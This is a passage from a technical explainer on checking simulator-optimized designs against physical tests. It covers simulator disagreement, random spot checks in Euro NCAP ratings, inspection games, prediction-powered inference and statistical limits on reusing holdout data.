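| PreScan | Pro-SiVIC | 78 of 229 (34%) | 211 of 400 (53%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | PreScan | 212 of 236 (90%) | 376 of 400 (94%) |

An engineer who searched only in Pro-SiVIC and then replayed the results in PreScan would conclude that the simulators nearly agree. Most of the disagreements were in scenarios that only the PreScan searches had found. Replaying one simulator's results covers only the region its search concentrated on, so the result supports searching for disagreement directly, although Borg and colleagues did not do this.

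The replays also help locate the causes. In 106 of the 151 PreScan violations that did not recur, the car and pedestrian no longer came close to each other, so the simulated motion differed. In the other 45, they still collided or nearly did, but the system detected the pedestrian. The team had reduced the scene to a straight road without buildings or shadows, yet the two default pedestrians still differed in clothing and running style. The link to Pro-SiVIC also lost about a fifth of its messages, so the team ran each scenario there 20 times and used the most frequent result, which reduces the risk of mistaking a connection fault for a simulator fault.

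Nobody drove a real car through these scenarios, so the comparison can't establish which simulator was right. But both simulators produced a violation in every scenario where the car went faster than 72 km/h. When engineers can't settle the disagreements, they can prioritize failures that both simulators produce. *Two is Better Than One* (2023), which introduced the digital siblings method, tested this policy against a digital twin, a third simulator that stands in for a particular vehicle. Combining two general-purpose simulators and favouring the failures they agreed on predicted the twin's failures better than using either simulator alone.

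### Choosing new data by disagreement

Disagreement can also guide the choice of measurements to add to a learned predictor's training data. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) describes the classic method, which trains several models on the same data, finds an input that half of them classify as positive and half as negative, obtains the true label, and retrains the models.

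Their simplest example is a guessing game with a hidden number between 0 and 1, in which each query reveals whether a chosen point is above or below the number. With P randomly chosen points, the average error is 2/(3(P + 2)). A large committee instead chooses points that almost exactly halve the remaining interval, and exact halving gives an error of 2⁻ᴾ/3. After 20 queries, these errors are about 0.03 and 0.0000003.

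The advantage depends on the strong assumptions that some possible committee member matches the truth exactly, the answers contain no noise, and the members are random draws from all the rules that fit the data. In a second example with simple linear classifiers, a committee of two did hardly better than random choice in the early rounds. In *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee*, Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992) proved that a two-member committee's error falls exponentially as long as the information gained per query stays above some positive minimum.

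Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested the idea on reward models for text summaries. From a pool of about 93,000 human comparisons between two summaries, their program chose 4,096 for training. At each step it drew 16 comparisons at random and kept the one on which the ensemble's members disagreed most. The resulting model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons, and two other selection rules did no better.

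To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human judgements with those of a model trained on all the data, so that they knew the true probability for every pair. The rank correlation between disagreement and actual error was 0.25 for an ensemble of three models and only 0.36 for an ensemble of 42. At best, disagreement accounted for about 13 per cent of the variation in error.

They suspect that the members were too similar. All of them started from the same pretrained language model, with the same mistakes, and differed only in the random starting values of the last layer and in which comparisons they received. Choosing the most disputed comparisons also selected only weakly for error. If disagreement and error are roughly normal with a correlation of 0.36, the most disputed of 16 comparisons has an error only about 0.6 standard deviations above average. People's preferences are also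 noisy, so a single answer about a disputed pair gives the model little information.

Gleave and Irving note that Christiano and colleagues had earlier found that a similar method needed less data on about three quarters of the simulated-robot and Atari tasks they tried. Most successful uses of ensembles train the members from scratch, which lets them differ more. Gleave and Irving's finding is therefore a warning about ensembles with closely related members, and it applies less to two physical simulators built on different equations.

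Later work fits this explanation. Eisenstein and colleagues found that separately pretrained reward models make better ensembles, which also points to shared pretraining as the problem, but they measured how well ensembles resist exploitation, not how well they choose training data. In 2026, Afrin and Shihab still described Gleave and Irving's experiment as the closest study of reward models, and proved that an ensemble's own scores cannot reveal errors that all its members share. Neither result establishes that choosing summaries by disagreement among more varied models would beat choosing them at random.

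A search with more varied members would still miss some errors. If the bead moves through a narrow pipe, the nearby walls increase the drag, but both formulas omit this effect. At 1 cm/s they give 2.0 and 2.1, so a search for disagreement would be unlikely to propose a test there, even if the true drag is 4.

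## Physical tests of randomly chosen designs

One physical test of the bead at 1 cm/s would expose the error. Choosing test speeds at random gives every speed a chance of being tested, including those where all the simulators give the same wrong answer.

### Predictions first, then the draw

In a spot check, the designer writes down a prediction for every design or operating condition that the claim covers. The designer then locks the list by depositing a dated copy with somebody else or by publishing a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the contents. Someone with no stake in the outcome draws the tests at random and runs them. Depending on the results, the tester may scale all the untested predictions by the ratio of measured to predicted performance, or throw them out.

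Suppose a team has to predict whether a robot controller will work on each of 200 combinations of floor, payload and speed. It checks ten and guesses the other 190, getting 57 wrong. If the team knows in advance which ten combinations the tester will use, it can check those and predict all ten correctly. If the tester instead picks ten at random after receiving the predictions, the chance that all ten are right is about 3 per cent.

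The team must also set the number of tests before the draw. If it can order more tests after a bad result and stop after a good one, it will report an average that is too favorable, even if every test is random. After handing over its predictions, the team must not change the controller, or the tests will measure a different controller from the one the predictions were made for.

### How many tests

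If a share p of the designs would fail, one randomly drawn design passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share that would fail | Chance that 10 tests catch a failure | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 299 |
| 5% | 40% | 59 |
| 10% | 65% | 29 |
| 20% | 89% | 14 |
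| 50% | 99.9% | 5 |

The size of the population hardly matters when it is large, so 59 tests are about as effective for a thousand designs as for a million. In a small population, each sound design tested noticeably raises the share of faulty ones among those left, so fewer tests are needed. If five of 100 designs are faulty, 45 tests are enough.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure share when every test passes. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 30 tests without a failure, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is about 10 per cent, and after 300 it is about 1 per cent. The rule slightly overstates the limit for short runs, giving 30 per cent for ten tests when the exact limit is 26 per cent.

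A tester who allows one failure needs 93 tests instead of 59 to support the same 5 per cent limit, and has to choose that allowance before testing starts. Tests that miss some faulty designs also raise the number. If a test detects only four out of five faulty designs, a 5 per cent failure share looks like 4 per cent, and the tester needs 74 tests instead of 59.

### The selected design needs its own test

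These numbers describe a population, but a search usually delivers a single design that is very different from a randomly chosen one. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 designs in a search are exploits and have the highest scores. The optimizer will select one of them, but 59 random draws would miss them all 55 per cent of the time. Even if all 59 designs work when built, the results are compatible with a failure share of nearly 5 per cent, or almost 500 exploits.

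The solar-panel search has the same problem. Building ten of its 200 candidates at random would show how well the simulator predicts the yield of typical structures, but would give little information about the open cavity that ranked first. The engineer has to build that cavity and measure its yield. One physical test of the selected design is more useful here than dozens of tests of random designs, provided the result isn't fed back into the search.

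Random draws are useful when there are many designs to accept. A company that prints a different bracket for each customer can't test them all to breaking point, but it can test a random sample of the brackets its simulator has approved. Random draws are also useful when a single design has to work in many conditions, as a robot or a car does. The sample is then drawn from a list of conditions, so it can't include a condition, such as a wet floor, that nobody has listed.

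The tester can also make some conditions more likely to be drawn than others. If each condition's chance of being drawn matches how often it occurs in use, the share of tests that fail estimates how often the product will fail in use. A rare condition that could kill someone will then seldom be drawn, so it needs separate tests.

### The head-impact grid in European car ratings

Euro NCAP, the European New Car Assessment Programme, uses this procedure to rate new cars. In one test, a laboratory fires a dummy head at the front of a parked car at 40 km/h and uses the measured deceleration to calculate a head injury score called HIC15, where lower is better. The bonnet and windscreen have too many possible impact points to test them all, so the laboratory marks out a grid and the manufacturer predicts the result at each point.

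Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Vulnerable Road User Impact* (2026) requires the full set of predictions before anyone marks or tests the car. Each prediction is a colour band worth between zero and one point.

| Colour | HIC15 | Points | Range accepted for this prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 650 | 1.00 | Below 722 |
| Yellow | 650 to 1,000 | 0.75 | 591 to 1,111 |
| Orange | 1,000 to 1,350 | 0.50 | 909 to 1,500 |
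| Brown | 1,350 to 1,700 | 0.25 | 1,227 to 1,889 |
| Red | 1,700 or more | 0.00 | 1,545 or more |

The accepted ranges allow for differences between laboratories. If a measurement falls inside the range, the point keeps its predicted colour. Otherwise it gets the colour that the measurement indicates, with no allowance for those differences.

Every car gets ten random tests, and the manufacturer may pay for up to ten more. It must say how many it wants when it submits the predictions, and Euro NCAP draws all the locations together, so the manufacturer can't buy extra tests after a bad result. The draw follows the mix of predicted colours. Manufacturers can mark a few places, such as wiper arms and headlamp glass, as unpredictable if they supply evidence. The laboratory tests one point in each of these zones separately. The draw also leaves out certain green points in the middle of the windscreen,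 but at least one test must fall there.

The laboratory adds up the points for the tested locations and divides by the points that the manufacturer predicted for them. The result is the correction factor, and it multiplies the predicted score for the whole grid. Euro NCAP works through a car with these ten tests:

| Predicted colour | Measured HIC15 | Predicted points | Points after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
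| Red | 2,783 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Green | 541 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Orange | 768 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Yellow | 814 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Green | 559 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Yellow | 372 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Red | 9,999 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Yellow | 751 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Yellow | 348 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Yellow | 600 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| **Total** | | **6.25** | **7.00** |

The last test measured 600, which would count as green, but 600 is also within the accepted range for yellow, so the prediction stands. The correction factor is 7.00/6.25 = 1.12. The manufacturer predicted 154.25 points for the grid, which the correction raises to 172.76. Separate tests of the windscreen pillars add 14 points and the unpredictable zones add 1.5, for a total of 188.26 out of 259. That is 72.7 per cent, or 7.27 of the ten points available for head protection. Without the correction, the car would have received 6.55.

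The correction can also lower a score. ANCAP's *Assessment Protocol Vulnerable Road User Protection* (2023), which sets out the rules of the Australasian programme and reproduces much of Euro NCAP's text, gives an example in which two of ten test points did worse than predicted. The correction factor was 6.50/7.00 = 0.929, which reduced the predicted score of 144 by about ten.

Ten tests give only a rough estimate of the factor. The differences in the Euro NCAP example imply a standard error of about 0.06, so a factor of 1.12 is compatible with predictions that were right on average. The rules still apply the factor in full, which keeps the scoring simple but moves some cars up or down by chance.

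Euro NCAP accepts the predictions only if the factor lies between 0.85 and 1.15. Otherwise it investigates the cause and decides how to proceed. The range was wider, 0.75 to 1.25, in ANCAP's *Assessment Protocol. Pedestrian Protection* (2017). If a car is predicted to score seven points in its ten tests, the current range allows up to four tests to come out one colour lower than predicted, compared with seven under the old range.

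A manufacturer that overstates the whole grid by the same proportion gains nothing on average, since the factor cancels the exaggeration. But the tolerance allows a manufacturer that expects a reading of 700 at a grid point to predict green, score 1 instead of 0.75, and still pass if the laboratory tests that point. The same applies just above each of the other boundaries, and random selection can't detect it because the rules count these predictions as correct.

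### Emergency braking and the cost of a wrong claim

Cars also earn points for braking before a crash. Under the 2026 weights in *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*, frontal collisions account for 60 of the 100 points for crash avoidance. The July version of Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) divides these collisions into scenarios, such as a cyclist crossing from the near side. Each scenario has a grid whose cells combine the car's speed with, for example, where the cyclist would hit the car.

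The manufacturer predicts a colour for every cell before testing begins. It can support the predictions with simulations that follow a separate protocol, or submit a "self-claim", which needs no evidence. Euro NCAP then draws three to five cells per scenario from the standard range, and two from an extended range with less common speeds and impact positions. The draw follows the mix of predicted colours but leaves out red cells, which earn no points.

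The tests in the standard range also include a complication chosen at random from those the manufacturer says the car can handle. The target might move slightly faster than usual, or a human driver might take over from the steering robot a few seconds before the crash. If the car does worse than predicted, the laboratory removes the complication from that scenario and repeats the test. If the car fails with the same complication in two scenarios involving the same kind of road user, it is counted as failing with that complication in all scenarios involving that kind of road user.

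Impact speeds have a tolerance of 2 km/h. If a car misses its prediction in a test without a complication, the manufacturer can pay for two more runs, and the car has to succeed in both. The extra runs protect a good car from an unlucky run, but they also help an unreliable one. A car that brakes in time on half of all runs would pass such a test 62.5 per cent of the time.

The share of the score that the manufacturer keeps depends on the number of passes and on the kind of prediction. For a scenario with five tests in the standard range, the shares are:

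| Tests passed | Predictions from simulation | Self-claim |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 60% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 0% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

Suppose a manufacturer claims green for every cell in a scenario, although a fifth of the cells are really red. An honest prediction would earn 80 per cent of the points. With five tests and predictions from simulation, the exaggerated claim earns the same 80 per cent on average. With a self-claim, the exaggeration earns only 66 per cent on average, because two failures lose all the points.

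But most scenarios have only three tests in the standard range. In those, the exaggerated self-claim still scores 77 per cent on average, so the expected loss from exaggerating is only three percentage points. Simulated predictions must meet separate acceptance criteria, and if they don't, Euro NCAP scores them as self-claims.

Euro NCAP doesn't routinely run physical tests of some claims. Head-on crashes are too dangerous for the equipment, so it draws cases at random and asks the manufacturer for simulation or track data, but reserves the right to run its own tests. For rain, fog and low sun, it relies on the manufacturer's data from real driving. A random draw makes it harder to prepare evidence for only a few favourable cases, but the evidence isn't independent because it still comes from the manufacturer.

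### Random checks, fixed checks and penalties

The theory of inspection games covers situations like these, in which one party checks another that may gain by breaking the rules. It grew out of work on arms control in the 1960s. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) presents inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing and shows how an inspector can benefit from announcing a strategy and committing to it.

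Ticket checks on public transport are a simple case, which Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, analyses for Munich. A passenger who buys a ticket pays the fare f. A passenger who doesn't pays a fine b if an inspector comes, which happens with probability p, so the average cost is p·b. The two costs are equal when

p = f / b.

With a fare of 3 euros and a fine of 60, fare dodging costs more on average than buying a ticket if inspectors check more than one passenger in 20. Munich's actual checking rate was close to the break-even rate, yet the city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors. Avenhaus suggests that the checks were not purely random, since habitual fare dodgers often recognized the inspectors before they could check them.

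For a treaty or a safety claim, let d be the gain from cheating undetected and b the penalty if caught. Cheating doesn't pay if the probability of escaping detection, β, satisfies

β < 1 / (1 + d/b).

If a claim is false for a share p of its cases, the probability β that n random tests all miss the false cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. When 5 per cent of cases are false and the penalty equals the gain, 14 tests are enough to deter cheating. Two tests are enough if the penalty is ten times the gain, but 47 are needed if it is a tenth of the gain. The usual standard of 95 per cent detection requires 59 tests, which is the number needed for deterrence when the penalty is about a nineteenth of the gain.

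A cheat can also choose p, and a small p is harder to detect. Let g be the gain from faking every case, and suppose that faking a share p brings in p·g. For small p, n tests catch the cheat with probability of about n·p, so the expected penalty is n·p·b. Cheating on any scale is therefore unprofitable if

n·b ≥ g.

An inspector who halves the number of tests has to double the penalty. If faking a whole grid would bring in 10 million euros in extra sales, an inspector who runs ten tests has to set a penalty of at least 1 million euros for a single false prediction. Losing a proportional part of the score, as with Euro NCAP's simulated predictions, does not count as a penalty here because it only takes back the gain.

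Heavy penalties become a problem when honest parties can fail by accident. Avenhaus shows that false alarms weaken deterrence, since a party that may be penalized anyway has less to lose by cheating. With false alarms, his basic model no longer has an equilibrium in which the inspected party always obeys the rules. The party obeys again if the inspector commits in advance to a suitable false-alarm rate and announces it. A published tolerance, like the 2 km/h for impact speeds, sets such a rate.

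Timing matters too. Suppose a supplier releases ten monthly versions of a robot's software, and a laboratory can test only some of them. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives formulas for a game of this kind in which the inspected party can count the visits, and a violation comes to light only if an inspection takes place in the same period. For a single planned violation worth 1, with a penalty of b, the violator's expected gain over n periods with m inspections is

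C(n−1, m) / s(n, m), where s(n, m) = Σ C(n, i)·bᵐ⁻ⁱ for i from 0 to m.

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. For ten periods the formula gives:

| Inspections | Dates known in advance | Random dates, penalty equal to the gain | Random dates, penalty ten times the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.20 | Below 0.01 |

If the supplier knows the dates, five inspections deter no better than one, because it can release the bad version in any of the other months. With random dates, every added inspection helps, and one inspection with the larger penalty does about as well as three with the smaller one. The inspector also has to check with the right probability each month. With a single inspection left, that probability is 1/(n + b), where n is the number of months left, including the current one, and b is the penalty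 divided by the gain. If the penalty equals the gain, the probability is 1/11 in the first of ten months and 1/3 when two months remain.

Von Stengel also shows that an inspector who commits to this random schedule can make the inspected party obey the rules while inspections remain. The inspected party is no longer deterred once it has counted the last inspection.

Random selection doesn't have to give every design the same chance of being tested. Avenhaus notes that inspectors should put more effort into areas where cheating is more profitable, and that cheating will concentrate there as well. A tester can likewise give extra weight to designs on which simulators disagree, as long as every design keeps some chance of selection. Fixed targets work well when nobody can react to them, so an engineer checking a simulator for accidental errors can test the most suspicious designs. Such a sample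 overstates the overall failure rate, so any estimate of that rate has to come from uniform random tests, or from weighted ones after a statistical correction.

Penalties also have to influence whoever or whatever chooses the designs. A manufacturer may exaggerate less if it risks losing its score, but a genetic algorithm runs the same way whatever happens after the search. Spot checks can therefore measure an ordinary optimizer's errors, but they don't deter them.

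### Volkswagen's defeat device

Regulators used to test car emissions on rollers in a laboratory, with a published schedule of speeds that every car followed. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that could detect this test. It used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. The software turned the emission controls fully on during the test and cut them back in ordinary driving, when the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

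More laboratory tests would not have helped. Every affected car passed on the rollers, so p was zero in the population that regulators sampled, and the chance of seeing a failure, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, was zero for any n. Drawing cars at random from the production line would not have helped either, because the driving conditions would have been the same. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by driving on ordinary roads with portable instruments. Since September 2017, the European Union has also required new types of car to pass a road test in which traffic, temperature and driving style vary within set limits.

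## Using physical results to correct simulated scores without using up the holdout

Euro NCAP scales a manufacturer's whole grid of predictions by a factor it measures in ten tests. A laboratory can correct its simulator's scores in a similar way, by adding the average difference between real and simulated results. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. It works well for a finished design, but if the search continues with the corrected score, the physical results gradually stop being an independent check.

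### Adding the average difference

Suppose a robot controller has an average score of 0.81 over 2,000 simulated trials. The laboratory draws 60 more trials at random and runs each one both in the simulator and on the robot. The real score is on average 0.12 lower than the simulated score of the same trial, so the corrected estimate is 0.81 − 0.12 = 0.69. In general,

estimate = mean of f over the N simulated trials + mean of (Y − f) over the n paired trials,

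where f is a trial's simulated score and Y its real score. The estimate is right on average however bad the simulator is, because the second term removes the simulator's average error. A bad simulator makes the estimate less precise.

With unlimited simulation, the precision depends only on how much Y − f varies from trial to trial. A simulator that overrates every trial by exactly 0.12 is as useful as a perfect one. Simulation helps only if Y − f varies less than Y does, which is the case when

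ρ > σ_f / (2σ_Y),

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated scores on the same trials, and σ_f and σ_Y are their standard deviations. If the two vary equally, the correlation has to be above one half.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied the method to a robot arm and called their version SureSim. The arm had to pick up about 120 toy kitchen items, and software generated a 3D model of each item from a single photograph. Each real trial and its simulated counterpart used the same object, starting position and random seed. A shift of a few millimetres can turn success into failure, so the team averaged each simulated score over 20 starting positions inside a 2-centimetre square.

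The team tested the first controller, which was trained only to pick up a tomato, on the other objects. With 60 paired trials and 700 extra simulated ones, the 90 per cent confidence interval for its score was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 for the real trials alone. SureSim used over 25 per cent fewer real trials than would have been needed to get the narrower interval without a simulator. The saving was just over 20 per cent for the second controller, a general-purpose model called π0 that the team had fine-tuned on seven objects.

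SureSim saved no physical trials when the team restricted π0 to three easy starting positions. The robot's average score was 0.983, so the real scores had a variance of only 0.014. The differences between real and simulated scores had a variance of 0.029, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was about −0.05. When the team included a harder fourth position, the correlation was 0.59 and the simulator was useful again. A laboratory can check this in advance by comparing the two variances on a few pairs of real and simulated scores before running thousands of simulations.

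The method also assumes that the paired and extra trials come from the same population. Badithela and colleagues had no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models, so the extra simulations used models from a public library. With the fourth position included, π0's average simulated score was 0.820 on the paired objects and 0.772 on the library objects. If the library objects are harder, the corrected estimate is too low for the kitchen items, and the confidence interval doesn't allow for that.

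### Working with 20 or 30 trials

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, used prediction-powered inference with 20 real trials at a time. Their evaluation platform, MetaFine, draws the paired trials, so a laboratory can't pick favourable ones. Three sets of 20 trials gave raw success rates between 55 and 75 per cent for the controller π0.5. The correction reduced the standard deviation across the sets from 11.5 to 2.6 percentage points. It also raised one raw estimate from 55 to 66 per cent, close to the 65 per cent found in a longer series of real trials.

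The individual pairs don't support such a large improvement. Simulation and reality disagreed on 19 of the 60 pairs. If the correction used these pass-or-fail results, the differences between simulated and real results had a variance of about 0.31, compared with 0.22 for the real results alone. A correction based on 20 pairs should then have a standard error of about 12 points, slightly worse than using the 20 real results alone. Luck probably explains much of the close agreement of three sets.

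Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, do without pairs. To test the claim that a controller's true success rate is μ, an imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and chooses a stake λ before each real trial. The outcome y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and it multiplies the gambler's wealth by

1 + λ(y − μ).

If the claim is true, the bets are fair, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The method rules out μ when the wealth reaches 20. The rates it has not ruled out form a 95 per cent confidence interval.

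The simulators only set the stakes. Suppose they predict a success rate of 0.7 and the claimed rate is 0.9. Chen and Weng's formula then gives a stake of −0.8, which multiplies the wealth by 0.92 after a success and by 1.72 after a failure. After 21 successes and 9 failures the wealth is about 23, so the method rules out 0.9. Had the simulators predicted 0.95, the bet would have gone the wrong way and lost, and 0.9 would have stayed in the interval. Bad simulators therefore widen the interval without making it invalid. The algorithm also shifts weight towards simulators that predict the real results well.

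In Chen and Weng's experiments, the intervals were on average 52 per cent narrower than those of the methods they compared against, and 32 per cent narrower with 30 real trials or fewer. The guarantee also holds after every trial, so a laboratory can check the results as it goes and stop when the interval is narrow enough. The fixed-size tests in the previous section don't allow this.

### Why a correction does not carry over to the next design

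The laboratory may stop early but may not change the controller. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026), which presents an earlier version of the betting approach, defines the task as estimating a fixed controller's performance. SureSim's proof likewise requires that trials for a given controller be drawn independently from one population.

Suppose the optimizer continues from the controller that scored 0.81 in simulation and 0.69 after correction. It finds a new one that scores 0.93 by pressing a finger slightly into the object, which the simulator permits. Subtracting 0.12 again gives 0.81, but on the robot the grip slips and the true score is 0.50. The 0.12 correction reflects only the simulator's error on the old controller's movements. Subtracting it from every score also leaves the ranking unchanged, so the optimizer still favors the same controllers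 as it would with uncorrected scores.

The laboratory could run new paired trials for every candidate. Each corrected score would then be unbiased, but the highest of them would tend to be too high. The variance of differences for the tomato controller was 0.054, so a correction from 60 pairs has a standard error of 0.03. If 20 candidates are equally good, the best corrected score will be about 0.056 too high on average, and the laboratory will have used 1,200 real trials. A correction that varies with the design, like the fitted discrepancies between simulators described earlier, needs fewer trials, but the optimizer then moves towards designs whose scores the fit overestimates.

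### Making the gap a second objective

In *The Transferability Approach* (2013), Koos, Mouret and Doncieux argued that a high simulated score often conflicts with good transfer to the robot, and they designed a search around this conflict.

Their algorithm occasionally runs a controller on the robot and measures how far its real behaviour departs from its simulated behaviour. A surrogate fitted to these measurements predicts the gap for untested controllers from their simulated behaviour. The evolutionary search then has two main objectives, a high simulated score and a small predicted gap, and keeps the controllers on the Pareto front. The engineer chooses from the middle of the front, between high-scoring controllers that probably won't transfer to the robot and low-scoring ones that the simulator predicts well.

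They tested this on a navigation task with the e-puck, a small wheeled robot, and on walking with a four-legged robot with eight motors. In both, about ten experiments on the physical robot were enough to find controllers that performed well and transferred. Koos, Cully and Mouret later used a similar method on a damaged six-legged robot, with a simulation of the undamaged robot as the model. In *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (2013), they report that the robot found a new way to walk after 25 tests and about 20 minutes.

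Ten measurements can support such a search because the surrogate only has to steer it away from behaviour that transfers badly, not predict the real score. However, the search also avoids controllers that do better on the robot than in the simulator, since their gap is large too. For a controller unlike any that has run on the robot, the predicted gap is little more than a guess.

### Retuning the simulator

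Physical results can also improve the simulator itself. Kadian, Truong and colleagues did this in *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) for Habitat, a simulator in which learned controllers steer a robot through scanned buildings. They scanned a laboratory room with obstacles in three arrangements, then ran nine controllers through the same routes in the scan and on a real LoCoBot robot. Half of the 810 runs were on the real robot, and those took 40.5 hours.

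Under the settings of a 2019 public competition, nearly all the controllers succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success on the robot varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.18 for success rate and 0.603 for a second measure that also rewards short routes.

One cause was that controllers exploited the way Habitat handled collisions. When a simulated robot hit a wall, Habitat let it slide along the surface, as many game engines do. It then recorded the distance travelled as the straight line between the start and end of the step, even if that line passed through the wall. Controllers learned to cut corners this way, and their recorded routes were shorter than the shortest possible route. The real robot stops when its bumper touches something.

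Kadian and colleagues tried sliding on and off, each with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements, and kept the combination with the highest correlation, which had no sliding and no movement error. The correlation rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the second measure, and the simulator ranked five of the 36 pairs of controllers in the wrong order, down from nine. One camera-only controller scored 0.80 on the second measure with sliding, 0.64 without it, and 0.61 on the robot.

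Kadian and colleagues chose the simulator settings and measured the improvement on the same real runs, so the final correlations are somewhat too high. Turning off sliding is justified anyway, because the real robot can't slide. Zero movement error is harder to justify, since real robots do move imprecisely, and the researchers suspect that their model of the error was wrong. They could have estimated the improvement fairly by holding back a few controllers and running them on the robot only after the settings were final.

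*What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) also found that the simulation set-up matters. Over four robot tasks, the correlation between simulated and real performance was −0.475 for a standard simulated benchmark and 0.895 for simulations built to match the real conditions.

Researchers now use the same measure for world models, neural networks that generate video of what would happen as a robot acts.

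| World model | Compared with the robot on | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| *DreamFAR* (2026) | 6 combinations of controller and task | 0.71 |
| *ProWorld* (2026) | 12 combinations of controller and task | 0.95 |
| HF-WM, from *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) | 6 controllers, 90 sessions each | 0.983 |

With only six points, the usual 95 per cent interval for a correlation of 0.71 runs from about −0.2 to 0.97. A constant error also doesn't affect the correlation, and DreamFAR tended to overestimate the robot's progress. ProWorld overrated weak controllers in particular. Its fitted line gives a score of about 34 per cent for a controller that really succeeds 20 per cent of the time. Adding recordings of failures to the training data lowered that score to about 27 per cent, although the correlation rose only from 0.93 to 0.95.

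HF-WM received the first image and each controller's full sequence of actions, so the controllers didn't have to react to generated images. None of these comparisons tested controllers that an optimizer had tuned against the world model. Habitat's low correlation came partly from controllers that had learned to exploit its sliding, so a high correlation on controllers trained elsewhere may not hold once an optimizer tunes controllers against the world model.

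### How a holdout wears out

Suppose a laboratory keeps 30 fixed test conditions out of the search, tries a design on all of them, and gives the optimizer the score. If the optimizer uses that score to choose its next design, the next result on the same conditions is no longer independent of the search. Even if the optimizer does not use the scores to choose designs, reporting only the best score overstates performance. If 20 designs each have a 50 per cent chance of passing each test, the best scorer will pass about 67 per cent of the 30 tests.

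An optimizer that combines results can overfit a holdout more than one that just picks the best. Suppose a holdout has 1,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers are random. The best of 100 random sets of guesses will score about 54 per cent. Someone who sees all 100 scores can reverse the guesses in every set that scored below half, then take a majority vote on each question. The vote will score about 60 per cent on the holdout but only about 50 per cent on new questions. The gain from this kind of vote grows with the square root of the number of sets, much faster than the gain from picking the best, which grows with the square root of that number's logarithm.

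The amount of feedback limits the damage. If the optimizer follows a fixed procedure and receives b bits about the holdout, it can end up at no more than 2ᵇ different designs. For one design fixed in advance, the chance that n random pass-or-fail tests overstate its success rate by more than ε is at most exp(−2nε²). Multiplying by 2ᵇ and setting the result equal to a failure probability β gives

ε = √[(b·ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2n].

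With 30 tests and β = 0.05, the bound is 22 percentage points with no feedback, 41 points after 10 bits of feedback and 53 points after 20. An exact score out of 30 carries almost five bits, so two scores carry almost ten. An ordinary optimizer may do far less harm than the bound allows, but the laboratory can't tell how much from the holdout scores.

In *The reusable holdout* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed Thresholdout, an algorithm for answering many questions from one holdout. It compares a design's score on the training data with its score on the holdout. If the two differ by less than a threshold with random noise added, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. Otherwise, it returns the holdout score with noise added and deducts one from a budget of B such answers. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering questions.

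They demonstrated it on 10,000 training and 10,000 holdout examples with random labels. An analyst who used an ordinary holdout to choose which variables to include ended up with a classifier that seemed about 63 per cent accurate on it, when the true accuracy was 50 per cent. With Thresholdout the false advantage disappeared. The theorem behind it states that all m answers are within τ of the truth, with probability 1 − β, if the number of holdout examples is at least a constant times

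(ln(m/β) / τ²) · min{B, √(B·ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}.

For 20 questions, a tolerance of 0.1, β = 0.05 and a budget of one answer from the holdout, this comes to about 600 if the constant is one. The constant in the proof is larger, which raises the figure.

Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder* (2015) is simpler and was designed for competition leaderboards. It announces a new best error rate only if a submission beats the previous best by at least a step η, and rounds the announced figure to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old figure. Competitors therefore learn little from small changes, and the whole history of announcements fits into few bits. After t submissions, the chance that the announced figure differs from the true error rate of the best submission by more than ε + η is at most

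exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2)·ln(4t/η) + 1).

For 20 submissions at 95 per cent confidence, with the best choice of η, achieving a total error of 0.1 requires about 28,000 holdout examples, and an error of 0.3 still requires about 1,050.

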